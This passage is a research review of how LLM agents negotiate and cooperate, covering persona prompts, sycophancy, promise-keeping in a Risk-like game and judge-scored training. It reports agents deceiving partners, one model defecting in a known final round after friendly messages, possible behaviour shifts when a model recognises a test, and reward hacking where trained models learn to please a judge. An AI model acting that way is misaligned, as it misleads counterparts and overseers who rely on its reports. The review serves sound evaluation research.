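*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a related failure. Bargaining theory predicts that the better-informed party will take most of the surplus, but the opposite happened in these negotiations. Here too, weak bargaining could be mistaken for consideration for the other party.

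Some scenarios also reveal more to agents than their designers intended. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) re-examined a six-party negotiation about building a sports complex. The parties' scores were secret, but everyone could see descriptions of the issues and role names such as "Environmental League". In one experiment, the main negotiator proposed a deal without talking to anyone. In many versions of the game, this did about as well as a full negotiation. The same check would be useful for two-party scenarios, because a test that an agent can pass without conversation can't show much about how agents cooperate through it.

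### Instructions and assigned personalities

A prompt can also assign an agent a personality. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) gave one agent a high or low level of one of five standard personality traits and assigned its partner no personality. In one task, the two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and had to agree on the order in which to rescue them from a burning museum. Highly agreeable agents reached consensus in 90% of cases, compared with 70% for disagreeable ones. In another task, a buyer wanted a refund and the seller wanted the buyer to remove a bad review. Agreeable buyers reached agreement in 20% of cases, and disagreeable buyers never did.

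Every agreement rate in the study is a multiple of 10%, which would be the case if each condition had ten conversations. If so, the difference between 90% and 70% is two conversations, which could easily be due to chance.

Other traits made more difference in the museum task. Consensus rose from 50% to 90% with openness, from 40% to 80% with extraversion, and from 30% to 90% with neuroticism. The prompt for high neuroticism described an anxious, insecure and easily stressed person, and the prompt for low neuroticism described a calm and confident one. Consensus may therefore be a misleading measure of cooperation, because an insecure agent may reach it by abandoning its own view, even when that view is better.

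Concessions may achieve little, as the refund dispute shows. Agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of their refund by the final turns, but four in five of their disputes ended without a deal. Disagreeable buyers conceded less than 10% for most of the conversation.

The main problem with inferring a model's disposition from these results is that the prompts assigned the model a character. A larger study would not fix this. The prompt for high agreeableness included the word "cooperative", along with "kind" and "trusting", while the opposite prompt included "argumentative" and "hostile". The experiment therefore tests whether a model is willing and able to act out an assigned character, and doesn't show how it would behave without one.

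Personas can also change how a buyer and seller divide a fixed surplus. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) ran 1,737 rounds of a sale in which the product cost the seller 40 units of a fictional currency and the buyer would pay at most 60. Sellers with a cooperative persona sold at an average of 43.88, those with no persona at 47.54, and those with a competitive persona at 55.96. By these averages, cooperative sellers kept about a fifth of the 20-unit surplus and competitive sellers about four fifths.

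Those shares are approximate because the researchers counted both failed negotiations and sales at exactly 50 as draws. For the same reason, the results can't show whether cooperative sellers closed more deals. The persona mattered less for buyers. Cooperative buyers paid 52.39 on average, slightly more than the 50.99 paid by buyers with no persona. The models date from 2024.

Other prompts tell both agents to look for an agreement. In one condition of *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) told two agents to "negotiate a division you both find acceptable". The agents had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 points a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good would give them 400 points in total, the maximum. Splitting both goods equally would give them 300,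 or 75% of the maximum.

The two models tested agreed in 90% and 93% of their 30 trials each, and their deals captured about 75% and 76% of the possible points. The agents followed the instruction to agree but mostly missed the better deal, which the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers replaced the open-ended instruction with a formal procedure for making and accepting offers, both models agreed every time. The larger model's deals then averaged 84% of the maximum, while the smaller model's stayed at 76%. Both were fairly small models from one company, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold for current leading models. But the design shows why an instruction to agree can raise the agreement rate without increasing joint gain much.

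Instructions about how to reason can also affect whether agents reach a deal. In the six-party game, GPT-4o Mini reached a successful deal in 30% of runs when its prompt asked for no reasoning steps, and in 70% to 80% when the prompt asked for steps such as inferring what the others wanted. García and colleagues ran only ten games per version, so the results suggest that the steps helped but are too few to determine which ones mattered.

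### How one side words its request

In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing one agent's words matters as much as changing its counterpart's instructions, using 1,049 conversations among fifteen agents. In each conversation, one agent, the requester, tried to raise money for a cause. The other, the holder, had won $100 in a fictional lottery. The holder's prompt allowed it to donate or invest some of the money if that seemed reasonable, but told it to prioritise keeping as much as possible. Each side had up to ten turns, and a judge model recorded every sum the holder committed.

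In half of the conversations, the requester spoke for one identifiable person in need, and in the other half for a group caught in a humanitarian crisis. Research on charity suggests that people may give more to a single named victim, though later studies dispute this. Requesters named an individual in 80% of their turns when speaking for one person and in 44% when speaking for a group.

Holders gave away similar shares of their endowment in response to appeals for one person (19.8%) and appeals for a group (22.0%). A study can fail to find a difference because it is too small, so Sadab and colleagues also tested whether they could rule out a meaningful one. They could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not effects larger than 0.15, so the results still allow for a small difference.

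The amount transferred depended far more on which model held the money than on which model requested it. Every agent met every other in both roles, so the researchers could separate the two effects. The holder's identity explained 47% of the variation, and the requester's identity explained only 2%. Part of this gap came from a few extreme agents, including three that almost never gave anything and two that the researchers had fine-tuned to persuade. Without these agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

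Sadab and colleagues caution that the holder's large share may partly reflect how strongly each model follows the instruction to keep the money. They didn't test a neutral prompt, such as one telling holders to give what they judged reasonable, which might shrink the differences between models. It might also give the wording of an appeal more influence, since a holder told to keep its money has little reason to consider who would receive it.

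The result also covers only one change of wording. Some features of the messages, such as explicit requests for a sum and expressions of urgency, still predicted the outcome after the researchers accounted for which agents were talking. Every dollar the requester gained was also a dollar the holder lost, so no deal could benefit both sides. A holder that refuses is protecting its principal's money, and its refusal is weak evidence of how it would behave if such a deal were possible.

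### Whether training makes models give way

Training may explain why models differ so much in how readily they yield. Albayaydh and Zhao offer one version of this argument, based on sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training can produce this tendency. A sycophantic agent might accept its counterpart's framing or concede too early, even if it fully understood the payoffs.

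The way researchers connect two models could make this worse. In Albayaydh and Zhao's published code, each agent receives its counterpart's messages as user messages. A model that tends to please its user then depends on its prompt to identify the sender as an opponent.

Albayaydh and Zhao call this a plausible hypothesis that their experiments don't test. Some evidence fits it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents based on GPT-4o. The two groups gained similar amounts, but people tended to insist on fair exchanges, while the agents made concessions and looked for proposals that the other side would accept. In SOTOPIA, GPT-4 tends to open at its own target, which looks similar. These observations show that some models concede readily, but they don't show why.

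In *LLM Rationalis?*, adding dialogue increased GPT-4o-mini's concessions, as expected if models concede to please a conversational partner. But GPT-4.1-mini rarely changed its strategy unless it had both dialogue and facts about the market, and then it sometimes made large, poorly placed concessions. Whatever the scenario, GPT-4o-mini's bargaining favoured buyers and GPT-4.1-nano's favoured sellers, and a general tendency to please doesn't explain why one role does better than the other.

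The fifteen agents in the fundraising game also varied too much for a shared tendency towards agreement to be the whole explanation. Under the same instruction, they refused the first request between 27% and 100% of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast gave away nothing in the tournament, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30% of its money despite being one of the stronger requesters. All the companies presumably trained their assistants to be helpful, but they may have rewarded agreeable answers to different degrees.

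Some concessions may result from weak bargaining rather than from training to please people. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* varied the models' capability while keeping the prompts fixed, and found that more capable models more reliably avoided deals that were worse for them than no deal. If training to please people caused such deals, more capable models should be just as prone to them, since they have presumably had at least as much of that training.

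Some experiments have changed the model's training. Sadab and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 8,000 persuasive dialogues in which the model always played the persuader and almost never declined a request. When playing the holder, the original model gave away 12% of its money, while the fine-tuned version gave away 84%. They then trained a smaller model on 842 turns from two holders that had refused everything, and its losses fell from 95% to 1%. These results, together with those from Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned hagglers, show that training on a modest amount of dialogue can make an agent much more yielding or much more stubborn.

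However, none of these experiments rewarded a model for pleasing people. They show that training can make a model concede readily, but not that rewards for pleasing people caused this in ordinary assistants. A direct test would put the same model into the same negotiation before and after training on human preferences, and check that both versions could work out their own payoffs. Without such a test, it is reasonable to suspect sycophancy when a model concedes readily, but sycophancy is a poor general explanation of how language models bargain.

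The fundraising game suggests a quick way to detect an agent that yields easily, whatever the cause. Holders eventually gave everything in only 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, but in 95% when it was over $50. Refusal rates from just twenty opening requests ranked the agents fairly well by how much they lost in their other games. This check measures resistance to requests, though, and an agent that refuses every opening offer could do badly in a negotiation where both sides have something to gain.

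### The same payoffs in a different form

Changes that don't affect the payoffs can still have a large effect on cooperation, at least when agents only choose actions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave the agents the same strategic persona in different formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain format and 23.0% of the time with a more descriptive one.

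The format of the persona also shifted cooperation by up to 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but by only 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Retelling the game in terms of morality or risk had a smaller effect, at most 19 points for any model. The descriptive persona may have had connotations that the plain one lacked, but the researchers intended the versions to match. Another team could easily choose either one without suspecting that the choice would decide the result.

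For three of the four models, changing the persona format affected cooperation more in self-play than against simple fixed strategies. The change altered GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the fixed strategies, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. One likely reason is that an early defection by one copy leads the other to defect as well. Self-play can therefore make a modest sensitivity to wording look like a sharp difference in disposition.

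*GT-HarmBench* (2026) added the numerical payoffs to realistic stories built on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Averaged over 14 models, choices that matched the selfish equilibrium rose by 7.7 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, and choices that were best for everyone together fell by 10.6. When given only the payoffs, without the story, the vast majority of models chose the selfish option.

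Changing the story around a game doesn't always change how models play it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) took a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, and retold it as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B kept contributing heavily, while o1-mini contributed somewhat more than before but still tended to rely on others' contributions. The study ran the new version only once, so it could have missed a modest effect.

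None of these games involves two agents negotiating in conversation. No known study changes the whole cover story of a two-party dialogue while keeping the payoffs fixed. Sadab and colleagues come closest, but they changed only whom the requester was speaking for. A fuller test could reuse the book, hats and balls, with the same points, and present the division as a dispute between flatmates in one version and between companies in another.

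There also appears to be no study of whether agents in two-party dialogue behave differently when they recognise a test. A model might cooperate in an obvious benchmark because it infers that evaluators want cooperation, or bargain selfishly because it recognises a textbook game. The shift in *GT-HarmBench* is the nearest evidence, since explicit payoffs make a story look more like a game. But explicit payoffs also draw attention to an agent's own gains, and a model could respond to that without recognising a test.

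To separate these explanations, an evaluator could give agents the same payoffs in two versions of a scenario and vary only the signs that it is a test. One version might call the conversation a benchmark, and the other might present it as routine work for a principal. The evaluator would also need to check whether the model noticed these signs. Until someone runs this experiment, a score from an obviously artificial dialogue is weak evidence of what the same agent would do in ordinary use.

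### What happens when the same characters meet again

Most of these tests end after one conversation, although real parties often deal with each other repeatedly. In theory, repetition can support cooperation even between selfish parties, because each can reward or punish the other's earlier behaviour. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* tests longer relationships by putting the same two characters through 40 consecutive episodes. Each episode has its own scenario and private goals, and the agents keep a memory of earlier episodes.

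When the researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 complete transcripts of earlier episodes, the judge, GPT-4, rated all three lower on both believability and goal completion as the episodes went on. GPT-4o's ratings fell the most. People who played the same episodes with a language-model partner kept high scores throughout.

The transcripts suggest that scores fell because the agents became confused, rather than because the characters' relationship worsened. Agents mixed up their own identity with the other character's and pursued goals from earlier scenarios instead of the current one. When the researchers replaced each transcript with a summary of 200 to 300 words, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 kept near-perfect scores, and Llama 3.1's scores declined much less than before. Only the form of the record changed, not the characters' history, so the original decline is better evidence about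 the agents' memory than about their willingness to cooperate.

Agents with summaries scored high because many episodes were unrelated, so an agent could do well by treating each one as new. The researchers therefore wrote five scenarios that required information or tactics from earlier episodes. The models' goal scores dropped sharply on these, even with summaries, while people's scores stayed steady. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long histories much better.

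The benchmark offers little evidence about whether repetition encourages cooperation. Its scenarios mostly don't let a character repay a favour or punish a broken promise, and it scores each episode separately. One recurring scenario comes closer, in which a character passionate about social work asks the other to donate to one charity after another, and someone who has already given may be less willing to give again. To measure how future interaction affects cooperation, an evaluator would need to run the same bargaining problem with and without later episodes that depend on the outcome.

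### Which features move the result

These studies used different tasks, models and scores, so the sizes of the effects below are not directly comparable.

| Feature changed | Effect on the result | Study | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent can read the other's goal | Goal scores rose from 6.95 to 7.45 for GPT-3.5 and from 7.49 to 8.30 for Mixtral | Zhou and colleagues | Helped to find mutual friends, but did not close the gap in haggling |
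| One model writes both sides | Deals in 94% of haggling scripts, against 30% for separate agents | Zhou and colleagues | Neither side had to persuade the other |
| Agreeable or disagreeable personality | Consensus in 90% or 70% of museum conversations | Han and colleagues | Possibly ten conversations per condition |
| Cooperative or competitive seller | Average price of 43.88 or 55.96 | Jeon and colleagues | Divides a fixed surplus |
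| Fine-tuning on persuasive dialogues | Share of money given away rose from 12% to 84% | Sadab and colleagues | One model, in a game with no joint gain |
| Appeal for one person or for a group | 19.8% or 22.0% given away, equivalent within a small margin | Sadab and colleagues | Prompt told holders to keep the money |
| Format of the same persona | GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0% | Ye and colleagues | Actions only, no conversation |
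| Numerical payoffs added to a story | Selfish choices rose by 7.7 points | *GT-HarmBench* | No negotiation between the players |
| Full transcripts of earlier episodes | Goal scores fell over 40 episodes, and summaries mostly prevented this | *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* | Reflects confusion more than willingness |
| Signs that the conversation is a test | Unknown | No study found for two-party dialogue | Explicit payoffs are only indirect evidence |

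## Games that record actions as well as talk

In most of the negotiations described so far, agents can't break a deal once they have made it. When two agents agree that one gets the hats and the other gets the balls, a program awards the points accordingly. In ordinary business, an agent that promises delivery by Friday still has to arrange it. Some games therefore let agents talk before each of them acts, so an evaluator can compare what they promised with what they did.

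Comparing an agent's promises with its actions gives better evidence of its disposition than a friendly conversation does. A selfish agent has good reason to make promises, and to keep them while it still needs the other party. But self-interest doesn't easily explain why an agent would keep a promise that it could break for its own gain without being punished.

Many of these games have more than two players. A third player gives an agent a choice of partners and someone to ally against, so agents may keep promises at a different rate in pairs than in groups. The methods for checking words against actions usually work for pairs too.

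### Promises in a four-player war game

In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player game loosely based on the board game Risk. The map has a region in each corner, and each player has a secret objective to control two diagonally opposite regions. There are only two such pairs, so at least two players always have the same objective. On each turn, a player can open one private conversation of up to eight messages, lend troops to another player, and attack. The rules don't enforce agreements, and the first player to complete an objective wins.

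The researchers ran over 1,100 games. In 82 of them, a person played against three agents. The 40 people who took part were students and faculty members from the researchers' university. The researchers then reran the same starting positions with agents in all four seats, drawn at random from six models by Google, OpenAI and xAI, which they call the reference agents. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest players, separately.

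To measure promise-keeping, the study used GPT-5.2 to list the specific commitments in each conversation, such as a pledge to send two troops or to leave a region alone. It was told not to count vague assurances like "I have your back" as promises of troops. A program then checked each commitment against the player's later moves.

Deception required a judgement, because a player can mislead others without breaking a promise. GPT-5.2 read the conversation and the private reasons the initiating agent had written for its messages, then judged whether that agent had lied, misled its counterpart or hidden its intentions in bad faith. There is no comparable figure for people, because they didn't write down their reasons.

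| Measure | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Deals accepted without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises to lend troops, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Negotiations with deception | Not measured | 20.2% | 31.2% |
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |

People kept fewer promises than the reference agents, but a gap of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). O'Neill and colleagues therefore overstate their result in describing people as significantly less reliable than language-model agents. Only the gap between people and Gemini 3.1 Pro is clear. The evidence that people and the reference agents differ in counteroffers is stronger, but it still falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). People also closed fewer deals. The researchers report their rate as 73.5% in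 one place and 83.5% in another, both well below the reference agents' 94.0%.

People and the reference agents also made different promises. People promised to lend troops in about one in 16 deals, while the agents did so in more than one in three. Lending troops strengthens a rival, so it is a greater sacrifice than staying out of a region the player doesn't want. The promise-keeping rates for people and agents therefore aren't based on equally demanding promises.

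Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the most promises but also deceived others more often than the reference agents did. When the researchers prompted agents to use deception where necessary, the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21.1% to 83.0%, and the agents' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Promise-keeping fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%, so an evaluator who checked only promise-keeping would have missed most of the change.

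An agent can lie about its objective to win an ally and then honour the alliance while it is useful. It may also lose nothing by keeping many of its promises. A better measure would count only the promises that the agent would have gained by breaking.

Telling agents to choose one partner and return to it every turn had the opposite effect. Deception fell to 7.4% and promise-keeping rose to 77.0%. The researchers suggest that repeated interaction makes agents more reliable. But the prompt described the other player as an "alliance partner", so the agents may only have been following the prompt.

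These rates are weak evidence about how a buyer and a seller would behave. Only one player can win the game, so players form alliances only to beat other players, and with just two players it would be pure conflict. But listing commitments and checking them against later moves would work just as well for a pair.

### When actions, reasons and messages diverge

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores separately what an agent does, thinks and says. Half of the benchmark's 24 games have exactly two players, including one-off and repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, loans that a borrower can refuse to repay, and insurance claims that a claimant can fake. The other half are group games, except for a simplified form of poker.

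Fixed rules score the actions. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, rates the reasons players give for their moves. A judge model also sorts each message into one of 15 types, such as a promise, a threat or a concession, and checks whether the player's later actions are consistent with it. The researchers tested 11 models and 50 people, with and without messages.

Models built to reason at length scored high on reasoning but much lower on communication. In the repeated two-player games, GPT-5 pro averaged 89.0 out of 100 for actions, 94.2 for reasoning and 75.5 for messages. In the hardest games, most of which involve groups and hidden information, it scored 92.0 for reasoning and 66.8 for messages. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". It suggests a gap in cooperative capability, since a plan that would benefit both parties is of little use if the agent can't get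 the other party to understand and believe it.

Xie and colleagues also report that people's three scores were much closer together than the models' scores. Their averages support this for the reasoning models, but not for every model. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were closer together than people's at all four levels of difficulty. In the hardest games, it scored 85.5 for actions, 84.7 for reasoning and 86.8 for messages, while people scored 80.7, 77.5 and 84.7.

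Similar scores don't show that an agent is honest, either. An agent that plays well, reasons well and lies persuasively could score 85 on all three. Comparing each promise with the actions that follow it is more informative.

One game shows what the separate scores can add. Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a short exchange of messages before each round. Both knew the tenth round was the last. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. An evaluator who saw only the first nine rounds would have called Kimi highly cooperative.

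Kimi's stated reasons had been changing well before the end. The judge rated self-interest in them at 34 out of 100 over the first three rounds, 63 over the next six and 94 in the last. Its messages stayed friendly, but the strength of their commitments fell from 79 to 55 and then to 22. Kimi avoided a clear promise about the final round, so the change in its messages was a warning sign before it defected.

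This is a single game, and a model's stated reasons may not be what determined its move. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the reasoning score as a measure of stated reasoning only. But the last-round defection is visible without a judge, and it is what a selfish player would do once its partner could no longer retaliate. An evaluator who wants to test whether an agent keeps its word should therefore include a round that both sides know is the last.

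### Private goals that get in the way of a shared task

Agents may also fail to cooperate because they handle private information badly. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of agents in a simulated household. Each agent knows things that the others don't, can't enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. Of the 300 tasks, 220 have three agents and 78 have two. In half of the tasks, agents have private goals as well as the team's shared goal.

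In one of these tasks, the team had to leave a fridge open, but one agent's private goal was to have it closed. That agent asked its teammates to move a toy fire truck, told them it would close the fridge afterwards, and then closed it. In another task with the same conflict, an agent said in its first message that its private goal required a closed fridge. A teammate replied that its own goal did too.

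Juneja and colleagues count both as failures to anticipate how others would respond. Teammates who know about a private goal can block it, and teammates who have been warned about the fridge can open it again. This is a fair criticism of the agents' strategy, but early disclosure isn't obviously a failure of cooperation. Although it may have kept the agents from achieving their private goals, it also gave the team a chance to deal with the conflict before anyone wasted effort.

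The charge of sabotage is also open to question. In both examples, the private goal directly conflicts with the shared goal because a fridge can't be open and closed at once, although the researchers describe private goals as not directly conflicting with the shared one. An agent that closes the fridge is pursuing a goal the designers gave it. Whether this is uncooperative depends on which goal should take priority, and unless the scenario specifies this, an evaluator can't tell disloyalty from obedience. Assigning points to both goals would solve the problem.

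Private goals didn't consistently make the tasks harder. On the harder set of tasks, four of the seven models had a slightly higher success rate when agents had private goals, and three had a lower rate. All the rates were below 10%, and no model completed any of these tasks in all three attempts. On average, the same models correctly answered 45% of questions about what the other agents knew.

The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when everyone could see all the private information, so most of the difficulty comes from working out what to tell whom, and when. In a manual review of 40 failures, they attributed 37 to such problems. In one case, an agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in but didn't say so until a teammate had put it in the wrong one. An observer might take such silence for deliberate secrecy, but the task involved no private goals to protect.

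Pairs face the same decisions about what to disclose as larger teams do, but don't have to pass information along a chain of teammates. The overall results combine the two, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often two agents would make them.

### Unfamiliar partners and new scenarios

An agent may cooperate well with the partners its designers had in mind and badly with others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* describes a 2024 contest that tested for this. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google. The teams could only write the code around the model, such as its memory and planning steps, so differences in score came from the design of the agents.

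The teams developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then scored the agents on 14 unseen scenarios with unfamiliar partners. The scenarios came from five settings: merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show built on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of these involve groups, but haggling can involve just two merchants.

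The organisers also varied how many copies of the submitted agent took part. In "resident" scenarios, copies of it made up most of the group, which tested whether they could keep cooperating despite a few outsiders. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. A two-party dialogue has no majority, but an evaluator can still test an agent against partners that its designers never saw. The organisers' partners included naive altruists, stubborn characters and conditional cooperators, all of which would work there too.

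The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than in the final tests. The organisers suspect that the teams had overfitted, tuning their agents to the public scenarios instead of making them better at cooperating in general. Some of the drop may also have come from uncooperative partners, which were included only in the final tests.

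The low average is out of date. Gemma 2 9B was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. The drop in scores is more relevant to current benchmarks, because developers can tune an agent to any public set of scenarios.

### How recent models play social dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on changing partners. It covers the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas, games with the same conflict between individual and joint gain. Three of the games have two players, and the fourth, a public goods game, has three. The agents can't talk freely before they act, and they are prompted to maximise their own points.

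When the agents played a game only once, the newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model) almost always defected. Gemini defected both with and without a reasoning step, so defection didn't require long reasoning. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in the two-player games.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish players. The table shows the average payoff, scaled so that 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the payoff in a simulated population where higher-scoring models gradually replace the others.

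| Added rule | How it works | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation | Players change partners each round and see a new partner's recent games | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation with more history | Players also see the recent games of that partner's earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
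| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 80% | 100% |

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why these rules can work. In this version, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players will cooperate until someone defects, and then defect for good. With an 80% chance of another round, the game lasts five rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns an expected 10 points. A player who defects immediately gets 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. A selfish player therefore does better by cooperating, and this holds whenever the chance of another round is above one half.

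A contract can have the same effect in a single round. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

In theory, all of these rules can support full cooperation, but the models cooperated much more under some than others. Repetition supported cooperation far better when partners stayed the same than when they changed. In the games with changing partners, the models were less cooperative towards players who had cooperated in the previous round than towards players with no history. Showing the models more of the history made this problem worse. An agent that cooperates reliably with one long-term partner may therefore not do so with a series of strangers, even when each stranger can look up its record.

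The models mostly explained their choices in terms of their own payoffs, including when they cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues find this encouraging because such cooperation doesn't depend on the models being kind, but that also makes it poor evidence of a cooperative disposition.

### Whether defection contradicts agreeable dialogue

Payoffs explain much of the difference between models that defect in nearly every one-off dilemma and models that reach a deal in nearly every negotiation. Self-interest favours an acceptable deal when a bargaining zone exists, but it favours defection in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. The same agent could therefore close 99% of its deals and defect in every dilemma without any change in its motives.

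The prompts differ too. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, while role-play scenarios often describe characters who are friends or colleagues. Such instructions can greatly affect cooperation. In an older study, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Strategies written under a prompt for a neutral attitude cooperated with one another in almost every round, much like those written for a cooperative attitude. With a prompt for an aggressive attitude, cooperation fell to 30% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude.

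This doesn't prove that models are cooperative by default, because a selfish player also benefits from cooperating for 1,000 rounds. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction that Tewolde and colleagues used, since the models and the length of the game differ as well.

In both kinds of test, there is also no real principal who loses anything from a bad deal or a defection, so neither shows how a model would act with a principal's money.

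Payoffs don't explain all the agreeable behaviour, however. In the war game, the reference agents promised more troops than others promised them, while people did the reverse and won more often. Prompting the agents to propose deals in their own favour raised their share of wins from 22.2% to 30.9%. Their readiness to accept offers was therefore making them lose games they were supposed to be trying to win. That readiness could reflect a habit of accommodating whoever they are talking to, or just poor strategy.

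A direct test would have the same models play a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with and without a free conversation beforehand, keeping the instruction to maximise their own points. Conversation wouldn't change the payoffs, so defecting would still earn more. If the models cooperated more after talking, the evaluator could check whether they had promised to, and whether they still cooperated with a partner who had openly refused to promise anything in return. Xie and colleagues run their games with and without messages, but their main scores combine cooperation with payoffs and other measures. Tewolde and colleagues leave negotiation before play to future work.

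## Training models on the scores

Developers can use a score to train a model as well as to test it. They have the model hold many conversations, score each one, and adjust the model to behave more as it did in the high-scoring ones. Training also tests whether a higher goal-completion score means that an agent handles social situations better. If it does, people's ratings of the agent should rise along with the score. If only the score rises, the model has learned to satisfy the judge, which researchers call reward hacking.

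A judge model's errors matter more when its ratings are used to train models than when they are used to compare models that weren't trained on them. A judge that slightly overrates confident replies may still rank untrained models sensibly, because none of them has adapted to this bias. In training, confident replies get inflated scores every time, so the model produces more of them.

Even with a perfectly accurate judge, training could reward the wrong behaviour, because goal completion covers only the agent's own goal. An agent could raise its score by taking more from its counterpart, as Lewis and colleagues' model did when it was trained against a compliant partner. An evaluator therefore needs to check the counterpart's results as well as people's ratings.

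### Imitation followed by self-training

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to do better in SOTOPIA. They first had GPT-4 write new scenarios from short prompts about everyday life. For example, it turned "travel without food" into a scenario in which two friends on a road trip are hours from the nearest restaurant. One wants to carry on, and the other wants to turn back or find a town. The researchers kept the training scenarios separate from the test scenarios but didn't check their quality by hand.

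In the second step, copies of GPT-4 acted out 100 scenarios, ten times each with different characters, and GPT-4 rated how far each character had achieved its goal. The researchers then trained Mistral to imitate what GPT-4 had said or done at each turn of the better conversations.

In the third step, the model that had imitated GPT-4 talked to a copy of itself. GPT-4 rated these conversations too, and the researchers trained the model on the top fifth. They call this self-reinforcement, and they also tried it on Mistral without the imitation step. They used only the goal completion rating to select conversations.

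In the main comparison, each model held 28 conversations with GPT-3.5 across 14 hard scenarios. The table shows how GPT-4 and people rated goal completion.

| Model | Its score from GPT-4 | Its score from people | Gap | GPT-3.5's score from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Mistral-7B | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 2.98 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 4.13 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 4.86 |
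| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 5.55 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 3.64 |

GPT-4, as the judge, rated the fully trained model almost as high as GPT-4 itself (5.71 against 5.89), but people rated it nearly a point below GPT-4 (4.29 against 5.25). People rated the trained model 1.40 points above untrained Mistral, compared with 2.46 in the judge's ratings, and only 0.21 points above GPT-3.5 playing against itself, compared with 1.50 in the judge's ratings.

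With only 28 conversations per model, these comparisons are imprecise. The difference people saw between the trained model and GPT-4 could easily be chance (p = 0.21), and the improvement they saw over untrained Mistral falls just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.059). The near tie with GPT-4 may also partly reflect the small sample, because on 140 hard conversations the judge put the trained model further behind (5.34 against GPT-4's 5.92). The widening gap is more persuasive than any one of these comparisons because it grew with each step of training.

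### Why the judge and people drifted apart

Selecting training conversations by their ratings favors those the judge overrates. Suppose people would give two conversations 6 out of 10, but the judge gives one of them 8 because the agent ends by confidently saying that everything is settled. Only that conversation enters the training set, and the model learns to make such claims whether or not they are true.

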